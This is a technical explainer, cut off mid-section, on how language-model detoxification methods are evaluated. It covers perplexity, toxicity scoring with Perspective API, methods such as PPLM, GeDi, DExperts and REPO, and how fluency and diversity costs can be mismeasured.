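# Measuring the fluency, perplexity and diversity cost of language model detoxification

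## What does detoxifying a language model involve, and what could it damage?

Detoxification is any change to a language model, or to how text is sampled from it, that makes insulting, hateful or obscene output rarer. Detoxification is needed because language models imitate their training text, most of which comes from the web. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave five models the openings of ordinary English sentences and found that all five sometimes continued even harmless openings with abuse. One of the five was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which most early work on detoxification starts from.

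The changes that make a language model less abusive can also damage it. A detoxified model may write clumsy sentences, repeat itself, wander off the subject, answer fewer questions correctly, or handle certain dialects and topics less well. Researchers measure this damage by comparing the detoxified model with the base model, which is the model before detoxification. Their measures do not all agree, partly because of how language models produce text and partly because of how each detoxification method interferes with that process.

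### Predicting and choosing the next token

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Some detoxification methods change the model's weights, the learned numbers that produce the scores. Decoding-time methods leave the weights alone and change how the software chooses the next token.

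Even without detoxification, there are several ways to pick the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Pure sampling draws at random according to the model's probabilities, and top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. This restriction helps because the softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, including absurd ones, as *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) explains. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed a threshold p, often 0.9. The set therefore shrinks when a few tokens hold most of the probability and grows when many continuations are plausible.

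*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced nucleus sampling, reports that pure sampling produces text less probable than human writing, while top-k sampling and searching for the most likely text produce text that is too probable and lacks variety. Because the sampling rule affects fluency and diversity even without detoxification, a fair comparison has to keep it fixed.

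### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text. For a text of N tokens it is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

If a model gives the four tokens of "The dog barked loudly" probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4, in order, their natural logarithms are about −1.386, −2.079, −0.693 and −1.386. These add up to −5.545 and average −1.386, so the perplexity is exp(1.386) = 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

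Suppose that detoxification lowers the probability of "dog", which can be an insult, from 1/8 to 1/128 and leaves the other three probabilities unchanged. The perplexity of this harmless sentence doubles to 8. If the method sets the probability of "dog" to zero, the perplexity is infinite, however well the model predicts everything else. A few tokens with very low probability can therefore dominate the perplexity.

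Some papers instead report the loss, which is the average inside the exponential in the perplexity formula. A loss of 2.40 per token corresponds to a perplexity of about 11, and a small difference in loss can mean a noticeable difference in perplexity.

"Perplexity" can refer to two different measurements. Held-out perplexity is the perplexity that the detoxified model assigns to human-written text absent from its training data. Output perplexity is the perplexity that a separate, usually larger model assigns to text written by the detoxified model. A model that produced the same bland sentence every time could do well on output perplexity while predicting human writing badly.

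### Scoring toxicity

Some early studies asked people to judge how toxic a model's output was. Others, including RealToxicityPrompts, scored it with Perspective API, a free online classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. Its toxicity score estimates the probability that readers would find a comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make people leave a discussion. Jigsaw trained the classifier on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Because the score is a calibrated probability, a text at 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than a text at 0.5, but not necessarily nastier. Papers usually count a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or more.

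The toxicity classifier appears less reliable on machine-written text than on web documents. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman and colleagues report that three of them judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs by hand. Their judgements agreed with the classifier on 88% of the documents but only 80% of the outputs, and the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65. They also found that scores rise with the likelihood that a text is in African-American English (AAE). Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) add in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that scoring model output is outside the intended use of a classifier built for forum comments.

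Toxicity scores from Perspective API can also change over time because Jigsaw regularly updates the classifier. For this reason, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, state that all their scores date from before May 2022. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, treat the closure as a lesson about measurement infrastructure for research. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to score a new detoxification method with the same classifier and compare the result with published ones.

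RealToxicityPrompts, the test built on these scores, consists of 100,000 sentence openings. Gehman and colleagues took sentences from a large corpus of English web text, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first half, about 12 tokens long on average, serves as the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are toxic and about 77,000 are not. The model being tested writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and the classifier scores them all.

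Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. If the highest scores for three prompts are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the expected maximum toxicity is 0.5 and the toxicity probability is one third. GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 on the non-toxic prompts and 0.75 on the toxic ones, and a toxicity probability of 0.48 and 0.88 respectively.

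Both are worst-case numbers. A toxicity probability of 0.48 is the chance of getting at least one toxic continuation in 25, not the share of GPT-2's output that is toxic. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, a 2.6% chance would be enough to produce that figure.

Welbl and colleagues point out that a 20-token continuation can give too little context for a judgement, and that cutting it off at a fixed length can turn a harmless word into something that looks like an obscenity. More important for judging what detoxification damages, neither number measures quality, so a model that answered every prompt with a row of commas would presumably score very well.

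### The methods and how each could do harm

**Filtering the pretraining data** is the earliest step a developer can take. Welbl and colleagues scored documents for toxicity in C4, a corpus of cleaned web text, removed those above a threshold and trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. A threshold of 0.2 left 85% of the documents, 0.1 left 57%, and 0.05 left 22%. A document that scores 0.06 is, by the classifier's estimate, 94% likely to be harmless, yet the strictest filter removes it. Filtering therefore risks losing coverage, because the model gets less chance to learn the subjects and ways of writing that are common among the discarded documents.

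**Fine-tuning on non-toxic text**, also called domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), trains an existing model further on clean documents. Gehman and colleagues selected the least toxic 2% of documents in their web corpus, about 150,000, and trained on them for three passes. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, describe the mechanism as deliberate "catastrophic forgetting", the tendency of neural networks to lose old knowledge while they learn from new data. But the training objective rewards the model for predicting the clean documents and has no term for toxicity, so the model is liable to forget anything those documents lack, not only the abuse. Wang and colleagues proposed a variant called SGEAT, in which the base model generates the training documents and Perspective API picks out the least toxic, so that the new text stays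 close to what the model would write anyway.

**PPLM**, the Plug and Play Language Model, intervenes while the model is generating text. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, attach a small toxicity classifier to the model's hidden states, the internal numbers that represent the text so far. Before each new token, PPLM computes how those numbers should change to lower the classifier's toxicity estimate, then shifts them a small step in that direction. For detoxification, it does this ten times per token before the model computes its probabilities from the shifted states. The strength setting is the size of the step, which determines how much PPLM changes the hidden states.

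Left unchecked, these shifts make the model produce nonsense. PPLM therefore penalises departures from the base model's probabilities and, as a final step, blends the shifted probabilities with the original ones. These safeguards can fail, as when the researchers steered the model towards scientific vocabulary with too large a step and it just repeated the word "experiment". PPLM is also much slower than plain GPT-2, taking 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2 in tests by Gehman and colleagues. They drew only 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM instead of 25, which makes its worst-case toxicity look lower unless they corrected for the difference.

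**GeDi** replaces the gradients with a second, smaller language model. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, train this small model to predict text under either of two labels, toxic and non-toxic. At each step it computes how probable the text would be under each label if a given token came next, and Bayes' rule turns the comparison into a probability that the text is non-toxic. The method does this for the whole vocabulary at once and reweights the base model's probabilities:

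$$P_{\text{new}}(x_t) \propto P_{\text{base}}(x_t)\cdot P(\text{non-toxic}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)^{\omega}$$

Here ω is the strength setting, which Xu and colleagues say defaults to 30. An exponent this large magnifies small differences. If one candidate token has a non-toxic probability of 0.55 and another has 0.50, the first gains a factor of about 17 over the second (1.1 to the power 30), regardless of how well either fits the grammar and context. GeDi then deletes many of the lower-scoring tokens. Krause and colleagues note that removing them makes the distribution more sharply peaked, which tends to raise the quality of samples and lower their diversity, so they used greedy decoding for every model in their comparison.

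**DExperts** works with two helper models, an expert and an anti-expert. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on online comments: the expert on some 1.4 million that no annotator had marked as toxic, the anti-expert on about 160,000 that at least half the annotators had. The method multiplies the base probability of each token by the ratio of the two helpers' probabilities, raised to a power α:

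$$P_{\text{new}}(x_t) \propto P_{\text{base}}(x_t)\left(\frac{P_{\text{expert}}(x_t)}{P_{\text{anti-expert}}(x_t)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

All three probabilities depend on the text so far, and the right-hand side must be rescaled to add up to 1. With α = 2, the value used in the detoxification experiments, a token's weight is cut to a sixteenth if the anti-expert assigns it four times the probability that the expert does. This is the intended effect for a slur, but the ratio also applies to harmless tokens, and two models trained on different sets of comments will differ on many words for reasons unrelated to abuse. Each such difference distorts the base model's probabilities. As a safeguard, the method chooses only among tokens in the base model's nucleus.

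**Word banning** is much cruder. It sets the probability of every word on a list of slurs and swearwords to zero. This blocks innocent uses of those words and still misses a lot of toxic text, such as Wang and colleagues' example "poor people don't deserve to live in nice houses", which contains no word to ban. It also makes perplexity infinite, as in the worked example above, whenever a test text includes a listed word. Gehman and colleagues tried a related but softer method, vocabulary shifting, which adds a fixed bonus to the scores of tokens that it associates with non-toxic text.

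**Rejection sampling**, or output filtering, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The model writes several continuations and a classifier chooses among them. Welbl and colleagues stop as soon as one scores below 0.01 for toxicity, and if none does after four attempts, they return the least toxic. Xu and colleagues always generate ten and return the least toxic. Each continuation is something the base model could have written, so there is little risk of garbled grammar. The selection can still do harm, because a classifier that treats every mention of a religion or of gay people as toxic will keep choosing continuations that change the subject. Generating the discarded continuations also takes extra computing time.

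Except for word lists, all these methods define toxicity using labelled comments or a classifier trained on them. Xu and colleagues attribute much of the damage to the labels, because annotators too often mark African American English and mentions of minorities as toxic. A method can therefore work as designed and still push the model away from civil text.

### What the early papers measured

Besides perplexity and human ratings, studies of detoxification use distinct-n and downstream accuracy to assess damage. Distinct-n, or Dist-n, indicates how diverse a set of generated texts is. It is the number of different n-word sequences in the texts, divided by their length. Downstream accuracy is the share of correct answers on separate language tasks, such as question answering or finishing a passage.

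The first papers on detoxification did little to check whether it damaged the model's output. Dathathri and colleagues evaluated PPLM's fluency and diversity with some care when they used it to steer topic and sentiment, but for detoxification they reported only how often four volunteers judged the output toxic.

RealToxicityPrompts tests toxicity, but its appendix also includes a check on model quality. Gehman and colleagues computed held-out perplexity on web text for DAPT, vocabulary shifting and a model trained with toxicity tags, and concluded that reducing toxicity had not weakened the models. They reported no perplexity for word banning or PPLM, the method with the lowest toxicity in their main comparison, so their conclusion does not cover those two methods.

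No two of the seven detoxification papers below used the same combination of measures. A method could appear to do little damage in one of them because the researchers had not measured what it damaged.

| Year | Paper | Base model | Detoxification methods tested | Cost measures reported for detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Dathathri and colleagues | GPT-2, 345 million parameters | PPLM | None (output perplexity, Dist-1 to Dist-3 and human fluency ratings for topic and sentiment control only) |
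| 2020 | Gehman and colleagues | GPT-2, mainly 124 million | DAPT, toxicity tags, vocabulary shifting, word banning, PPLM | Held-out perplexity on web text, except for word banning and PPLM |
| 2020 | Krause and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | GeDi | Human ratings of linguistic quality from 1 to 4, on 100 samples per model |
| 2021 | Xu and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | DAPT, PPLM, GeDi, rejection sampling | Held-out perplexity on tweets, split by dialect and by mention of minorities; human choices between pairs on topicality, fluency and style |
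| 2021 | Liu and colleagues | GPT-2 Large | DExperts, DAPT, PPLM, GeDi | Output perplexity under GPT-2 XL; Dist-1 to Dist-3; human choices between pairs on fluency and topicality |
| 2021 | Welbl and colleagues | Their own model, 1.4 billion | Pretraining filter, rejection sampling, PPLM | Held-out loss, also split by toxicity, topic and dialect; accuracy on LAMBADA, a word-prediction task; human ratings of grammar, comprehensibility and consistency |
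| 2022 | Wang and colleagues | Their own models, 126 million to 530 billion | DAPT, SGEAT, word banning, rejection sampling, DExperts | Held-out perplexity; average accuracy on nine downstream tasks |

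## What does held-out perplexity reveal about a detoxified model?

Held-out perplexity measures how well a detoxified model predicts human writing, including words the model would seldom generate itself. The model generates no text during the test. Perplexity rises when detoxification makes human writing less probable. For example, a model that can no longer continue news reports about murders may still generate fluent text because its output covers other subjects, but its perplexity will rise on test text that includes such reports.

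Some human writing is abusive, and a model that has stopped producing insults will usually predict them badly, so its perplexity on text full of insults will go up. Average perplexity over a whole test corpus therefore combines increases caused by damage to the model with increases caused by successful detoxification. The main difficulty in using the measure is telling them apart.

### Losses after filtering the training data

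Welbl and colleagues made the two easier to separate by sorting their test text by toxicity. They measured the loss of 1.4-billion-parameter models, trained with and without data filtering, on held-out C4 documents grouped by toxicity score and on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For comparison, they also tested a 417-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered data. The table gives each model's loss per token, with perplexity in brackets.

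| Model | Least toxic C4 documents (score below 0.1) | Most toxic C4 documents (score 0.5 or more) | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion, unfiltered | 2.30 (10.0) | 2.62 (13.7) | 2.87 (17.6) |
| 1.4 billion, threshold 0.2 | 2.33 (10.3) | 3.16 (23.6) | 2.93 (18.7) |
| 1.4 billion, threshold 0.1 | 2.32 (10.2) | 3.28 (26.6) | 2.97 (19.5) |
| 1.4 billion, threshold 0.05 | 2.47 (11.8) | 3.52 (33.8) | 3.14 (23.1) |
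| 417 million, unfiltered | 2.55 (12.8) | 2.91 (18.4) | 3.19 (24.3) |

With the strictest filter, the loss rises by 0.90 on the most toxic documents and by 0.17 on the least toxic. Welbl and colleagues express these as increases of 34% and 7%, but percentages of a loss are hard to interpret because the loss is a logarithm. In perplexity, the same changes are increases of 146% and 19%. On Wikipedia, perplexity rises by 31%, although its articles presumably contain very little abuse.

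Shrinking the model from 1.4 billion parameters to 417 million, without any filtering, raises the loss by 0.25 on the least toxic web text and by 0.32 on Wikipedia. Applying the strictest filter to the larger model raises it by 0.17 and 0.27 on the same texts. The filter therefore cancels about two thirds of the improvement from the extra billion parameters on clean web text, and more than four fifths on Wikipedia. On LAMBADA, the word-prediction task, the filtered model was less accurate than the small one.

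Milder filters offer a better trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving the model's fit to non-toxic text. A threshold of 0.2 raises the loss on the most toxic text by 0.54, which is 60% of the strictest filter's effect, and raises it on the least toxic text by only 0.03. Tightening the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the loss on the least toxic text by 0.15, but lowers the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts only from 0.20 to 0.17, compared with 0.44 without a filter. The same step has a larger effect on toxic prompts, lowering the toxicity probability from 0.56 to 0.41.

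However, differences of a few hundredths in loss deserve some caution. Welbl and colleagues give the unfiltered model's loss on C4 as 2.40 in one place and 2.37 in another, a gap as large as the mildest filter's whole effect on clean text.

The sudden rise in perplexity on clean text at a threshold of 0.05 seems more likely to come from gaps in the training data than from its smaller size. The least toxic test documents are those that score below 0.1. A threshold of 0.1 keeps all such documents in the training data, but a threshold of 0.05 removes those between 0.05 and 0.1, so the model is tested on some documents of a kind it never trained on. A shortage of data could also play a part, since only 22% of the corpus remained, but every model trained for the same number of steps, and Welbl and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting on the smaller datasets.

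### How much of the rise is intended?

The filter is meant to make abuse less probable, but the intended rise in loss on toxic text explains almost none of the average increase on C4, because only 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or more for toxicity. If toxic and clean documents are about equally long, a rise of 0.90 on 0.6% of the text adds about 0.005 to the average loss. The strictest filter adds 0.17 on even the least toxic documents. Nearly all of the increase in the average must therefore come from text that scores below 0.5.

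The rise in perplexity on toxic text is also only a partial success, because the classifier places some harmless documents in the top band. Wang and colleagues found that the highest-scoring document in their pretraining corpus, at 0.993, was an advertisement for a cleaning company in Hertfordshire. Human judgement does not settle every case either. The instructions for Welbl and colleagues' raters did not make clear whether a passage counts as toxic if it quotes abuse to disagree with it, and a model that has become worse at predicting such passages has lost a useful ability.

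The ability to predict abuse also appears to help with recognising it, as a model that has seen little abuse was a slightly worse basis for a toxicity classifier. When Welbl and colleagues trained PPLM's toxicity classifier on the hidden states of their most strictly filtered model, it reached an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.78 on the unfiltered model. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that are flagged; 1 is perfect.)

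### Which text to test on

Wang and colleagues measured perplexity on held-out documents from their pretraining corpus, a mixture of 15 English datasets. They suspected that perplexity rose after detoxification both because the test set contained toxic documents and because the clean documents used for fine-tuning covered some subjects poorly. To separate these causes, they recomputed perplexity on the least toxic 50%, 10% and 5% of the test documents.

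Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on self-generated text, a method they call SGEAT. The model's perplexity rose by 1.01 on the full test set, from 10.18 to 11.19, and by 0.88 on the least toxic 5% of that set, from 9.07 to 9.95. They conclude that the toxic documents cause part of the increase.

That conclusion depends on subtracting one perplexity from another, but the cleaner text starts from a lower perplexity. Perplexity rises by 9.9% on the full set and 9.7% on the cleanest 5%, so the increase in loss on the cleanest documents is about 98% of the increase on the full set. Forgetting abusive text therefore explains hardly any of SGEAT's higher perplexity.

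Perplexity can rise even when detoxification fails. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on online comments that human annotators had marked as non-toxic. Perplexity rose 13%, from 10.18 to 11.51, and expected maximum toxicity rose slightly, from 0.57 to 0.58. They attribute the failure to the comments, which were more toxic on average than their other fine-tuning data and differed in kind from the pretraining corpus.

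Testing on the pretraining corpus favours any method that trains on documents from the same corpus. DAPT does this, which may be one reason its perplexity rose by only 0.22 in the same experiments.

Wikipedia is a common alternative. Because it contains little abuse, a rise in perplexity on it is nearly all due to damage to the model. But its articles share one formal style, so they are a poor test of slang, dialogue or personal writing, where toxicity scores are likely to be higher and a filter is likely to remove more. A method could ruin the model's ability to predict casual conversation or particular dialects without changing its perplexity on Wikipedia.

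Perplexities are not comparable between models with different vocabularies, even on the same Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is an average per token, and a model that splits words into more pieces makes more predictions, many of them easy, such as the end of a word it has already begun. The effect of detoxification on perplexity is the change from the base model to its detoxified version, measured on the same text with the same vocabulary. Absolute perplexities are weak evidence of which of two different models is better.

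### Why word banning looks ruinous and rejection sampling looks free

Wang and colleagues tested word banning with a public list of profanities and slurs, and perplexity was infinite even on the least toxic 10% of their test documents. At least one listed word must therefore occur in those documents. But the model's average accuracy on downstream tasks stayed at 54.3%.

If the ban divided the probability of each listed word by a million instead of setting it to zero, every occurrence in the test text would add ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, to the total loss. With one occurrence in 10,000 tokens, the average loss would rise by 0.0014 and the perplexity by 0.14%. A user could hardly tell this softened ban from the original, which makes the perplexity infinite. An infinite perplexity therefore shows only that a banned word appears somewhere in the test text, not how often it appears or how much worse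 the model has become at anything else.

Rejection sampling can lower toxicity without changing the reported perplexity. In tests by Wang and colleagues, using up to four continuations per prompt lowered the toxicity probability from 59% to 39%. They list the perplexity as 10.18, the same as the base model's. For SGEAT, they list 11.19 both with and without rejection sampling.

These values don't change because they are calculated from the model's own token probabilities, which the filter doesn't affect. The filter acts only on finished continuations and leaves the model's weights the same. But the model and filter together produce some texts more often than the model alone would, and others less often. A perplexity for the combination should reflect this.

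### How little a filter can add to the loss

Welbl and colleagues worked out a limit on the effect. Take a filter that examines a finished document x of n tokens and accepts it with probability c(x). After a rejection, the model writes another document and the filter examines that one, until it accepts something. Assume that every document, however toxic, has at least a small chance e of acceptance, which also keeps the process from running forever. The probability that the model and filter together produce x is then

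$$P_{\text{filtered}}(x)=\frac{P(x)\,c(x)}{Z}$$

where P(x) is the probability under the model alone and Z is the average acceptance rate over everything the model writes. Z cannot exceed 1, so dividing by it cannot make the result smaller, and c(x) is never less than e. It follows that

$$P_{\text{filtered}}(x)\;\ge\; e\,P(x)$$

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality, and dividing by n turns it into a statement about the loss per token, L:

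$$L_{\text{filtered}}(x)\;\le\; L(x)-\frac{\ln e}{n}$$

With e = 0.01 and n = 100, the last term is 4.605 divided by 100, or about 0.046, so a perplexity of 10 could rise to 10.5 at most. The limit is low because the filter reduces a document's probability only once, and the average spreads that reduction over all its tokens. For a document of 1,000 tokens, the limit is 0.0046. Even with a much harsher filter, where e is one in a hundred million, the limit for 100 tokens is only 0.18.

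The derivation holds whatever the filter rejects. Welbl and colleagues imagine a classifier that flags every text mentioning female actors as toxic. Suppose that 10% of a model's documents mention them, that all documents are 100 tokens long, and that the filter accepts 1% of these documents and all others. The share of documents about female actors falls from 10% to about 0.1%. On a test set that still has the original 10%, the average loss rises by less than 0.004, and a perplexity of 10 becomes 10.04. A table of results would show practically no change in perplexity, even though the system has almost stopped writing about female actors.

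In the same paper, Welbl and colleagues estimated how much various filters could raise a real model's loss on Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors and about people from four ethnic groups. Rejecting sentences at a toxicity threshold of 0.05, with an e of one in a hundred million, added at most 0.02 to 0.05 to the loss, depending on the group. A threshold of 0.01 added at most 0.21 to 0.30.

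They also considered a filter that returns the least toxic of four texts. The limit derived above does not cover this filter, because it has no minimum acceptance rate, so they estimated its loss gap separately at 0.09 to 0.13. A gap of 0.13 would make perplexity 14% higher, whereas Wang and colleagues list an increase of zero for a similar procedure. But the 0.09 to 0.13 figures are upper estimates for single sentences, and the gap per token would be smaller for whole articles.

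Welbl and colleagues therefore warn that although a large gap in loss can demonstrate bias, a small gap does not show that bias is absent. They extend the warning to filtered training data, because a model that learned perfectly from another model's filtered output would inherit the filter's bias along with the small loss gap.

The increases in their own table are too large to explain this way. A rise of 0.17 per token makes a 100-token document about 24 million times less probable, whereas making such documents a hundred times rarer would add only 0.046 per token. The strictly filtered model has probably also become worse at predicting the words within documents, which held-out perplexity is well suited to detect.

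### Wikipedia perplexity in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still test detoxified models on Wikipedia text. In *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair*, Li and Wang (2025) compare ways of choosing examples for correcting a toxic model. They measure the perplexity of four models, with 0.8 billion to 2.8 billion parameters, on the LAMBADA passages and on WikiText-2, which is smaller than WikiText-103. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) also uses WikiText, but sensibly adds a measure of repetition in the model's own output, which a test on human text cannot detect.

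In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) report WikiText-2 perplexity for their method, REPO. REPO trains on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one toxic and one non-toxic. An anchoring term in the training objective keeps the model's probabilities on the non-toxic text close to those of the base model at every token.

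A small classifier learns to predict from the hidden state at each token whether the continuation is toxic, while an erasure term trains the language model to make the classifier fail. If the hidden states for toxic and non-toxic text become indistinguishable, the model should have little basis for continuing an abusive passage abusively.

The results below are for GPT-2 Small. Toxicity is the average score on the challenge set of RealToxicityPrompts, 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic output. SURE is an earlier erasure method from image classification that the researchers adapted for comparison.

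| Model | WikiText-2 perplexity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.04 | 0.512 |
| Fine-tuning on the non-toxic continuations only | 45.77 | 0.445 |
| SURE-style erasure | 34.04 | 0.375 |
| REPO | 28.23 | 0.191 |

REPO reduces toxicity the most and raises perplexity by only 0.7%, while plain fine-tuning barely reduces toxicity and raises perplexity by 63%. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues give different perplexities in their text, 23.6 for REPO and 34 for plain fine-tuning, which contradict their table. The table is probably more reliable, since a second table in the paper repeats its value for REPO.

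The training target may explain much of the difference between REPO and plain fine-tuning. The non-toxic continuations come from greedy decoding, so they contain only the model's most probable token at each step. Plain fine-tuning pushes the probability of that token towards 1, which lowers the probability of every alternative that a human writer might have used. REPO's anchoring term preserves the base model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

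Still, the 0.7% rise may be close to a best case. The 24,576 training pairs start from WikiText sentences, and the test text also comes from Wikipedia. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues describe WikiText-2 as a neutral dataset that they excluded from the detoxification training, but it closely resembles the text on which the anchoring term holds the model to its original behaviour. Perplexity on online comments or dialogue might have risen more.

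They also measured perplexity separately on toxic and non-toxic continuations, much as Welbl and colleagues did with C4. It rose from 18.1 to 70.8 on the toxic continuations and hardly changed on the non-toxic ones. A model wrote these continuations, so this is not strictly held-out perplexity, but the split does separate the intended effect from unintended damage.

A larger rise in perplexity on toxic text is not necessarily better. RMU, a competing method that pushes the hidden states for toxic text in a random direction, raised perplexity on toxic continuations to 2,080. The model then answered toxic prompts with mostly unintelligible text.

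High perplexity on toxic text does not prove that a detoxified model has lost the ability to produce it. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues fine-tuned detoxified versions of GPT-2 Medium on ten toxic examples to see how much toxicity would return. Average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts rose from 0.21 to 0.29 for REPO, and from 0.23 to 0.38 for NPO, a method that trains the model to make toxic continuations less likely. The base model had scored 0.51. The two detoxified models started out almost equally toxic, but NPO's toxicity rose about twice as much.

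## What does perplexity under a larger model say about generated text?

Output perplexity tests the text that a detoxified model generates, which is all a user sees and which held-out perplexity does not test. A separate language model, called the scorer, computes it. Papers usually report output perplexity as fluency, assuming that the scorer gives well-formed text a higher probability than garbled text.

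The measure takes little compute and works for every detoxification method, including word banning and rejection sampling, for which held-out perplexity is of little use. Researchers can also use it to compare models with different vocabularies, because the same scorer, with one vocabulary, scores all the text.

### The DExperts protocol

In their 2019 paper on PPLM, Dathathri and colleagues measured the perplexity of generated text under a separately trained language model to check whether the text deteriorates as the strength setting goes up. Their sampling procedure also discarded passages that repeated words too often. That step matters because repetition lowers perplexity, as later work showed.

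Liu and colleagues applied the measure to detoxification in 2021, and several later papers copied their protocol. They drew 10,000 non-toxic prompts at random from RealToxicityPrompts. Each model generated the usual 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, using nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9. They then reported the mean perplexity of the continuations under GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Their base model, GPT-2 Large, had a mean perplexity of 25.45. PPLM was so slow that they ran it on only 1,000 of the prompts.

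*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) and *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) used the same prompts and scorer. Both took the results for older methods from the DExperts paper instead of rerunning those methods. *From One to Many* (Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) adopted the DExperts measures of fluency and diversity for a study of nine languages.

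Researchers also use these measures to choose a method's settings. Liu and colleagues chose a strength of α = 2 based on the trade-off between toxicity and fluency, and Pozzobon and colleagues searched for settings that balanced toxicity reduction against text quality. If perplexity is an inaccurate measure of text quality, researchers can choose the wrong strength as well as rank methods incorrectly.

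### Entropy plus divergence

A short derivation shows what output perplexity measures. Let q(x) be the probability that the detoxified model generates a text x, and p(x) the probability that the scorer gives it. For simplicity, assume that every text has n tokens. The scorer's average loss on a whole generated text splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x q(x)\ln p(x)=\underbrace{-\sum_x q(x)\ln q(x)}_{H(q)}+\underbrace{\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}}_{D(q\,\|\,p)}$$

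H(q) is the entropy of the generated text. It is zero if the model always writes the same thing, and high if many texts are about equally likely. D(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the scorer. It is zero if the two give every text the same probability, and it grows when the model often generates texts that the scorer considers improbable. Dividing by the number of tokens and taking the exponential gives the perplexity:

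$$\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{output}}=\exp\left(\frac{H(q)+D(q\,\|\,p)}{n}\right)$$

For held-out perplexity, people write the text and the detoxified model scores it. If h(x) is the probability that a person writes x, the same steps give

$$\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{held-out}}=\exp\left(\frac{H(h)+D(h\,\|\,q)}{n}\right)$$

The entropy of human writing, H(h), doesn't depend on the model, so detoxification can change held-out perplexity only through the divergence D(h‖q). This divergence weights each text by how often people write it, so it becomes large when the model gives little probability to something people write. The divergence in output perplexity, D(q‖p), runs in the opposite direction. It weights each text by how often the model generates it, so a text the model never generates adds nothing, however common it is in human writing.

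The perplexity of generated text can fall because the text has moved closer to what the larger model predicts, or because it has become less varied. Perplexity alone is not enough to tell which caused the drop.

### An example with four continuations

Suppose a prompt has only four possible continuations, each a single token, with true probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and that the base model and the scorer both assign these probabilities. The entropy is 1.280 and the divergence is zero, so both kinds of perplexity are exp(1.280), or about 3.60.

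Suppose the fourth continuation is toxic. Detoxification removes it and rescales the other three to 0.444, 0.333 and 0.222. Held-out perplexity becomes infinite, because people still write the fourth continuation one time in ten. But output perplexity improves to 3.21, because the divergence rises by 0.105 while the entropy falls by about twice as much. Measured by output perplexity, the detoxified model is more fluent than the base model, although it writes the three remaining continuations in the same proportions as before.

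The table adds three other changes to the same base model.

| Model | Entropy | Divergence from scorer | Output perplexity | Held-out perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.280 | 0 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| Never writes the fourth continuation | 1.061 | 0.105 | 3.21 | Infinite |
| Writes the fourth one time in 1,000 | 1.068 | 0.100 | 3.21 | 5.19 |
| Always writes the first | 0 | 0.916 | 2.50 | Infinite |
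| Never writes the first | 1.011 | 0.511 | 4.58 | Infinite |

The model that always writes the same continuation has the lowest output perplexity. No other model can score below 2.50 with this scorer, so minimising output perplexity alone would produce a model with no variety.

The last row shows the opposite error. If the toxic continuation is the most probable one, removing it raises output perplexity to 4.58, even though the remaining text is as well written as before. Removing texts lowers the score if their average loss under the scorer is higher than that of the remaining texts, and raises it if lower. With toxic prompts, abuse may well be the most predictable continuation, so a method that avoided it perfectly could appear to damage fluency. The non-toxic prompts in the DExperts protocol should reduce this problem.

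### Predictable text is not always good text

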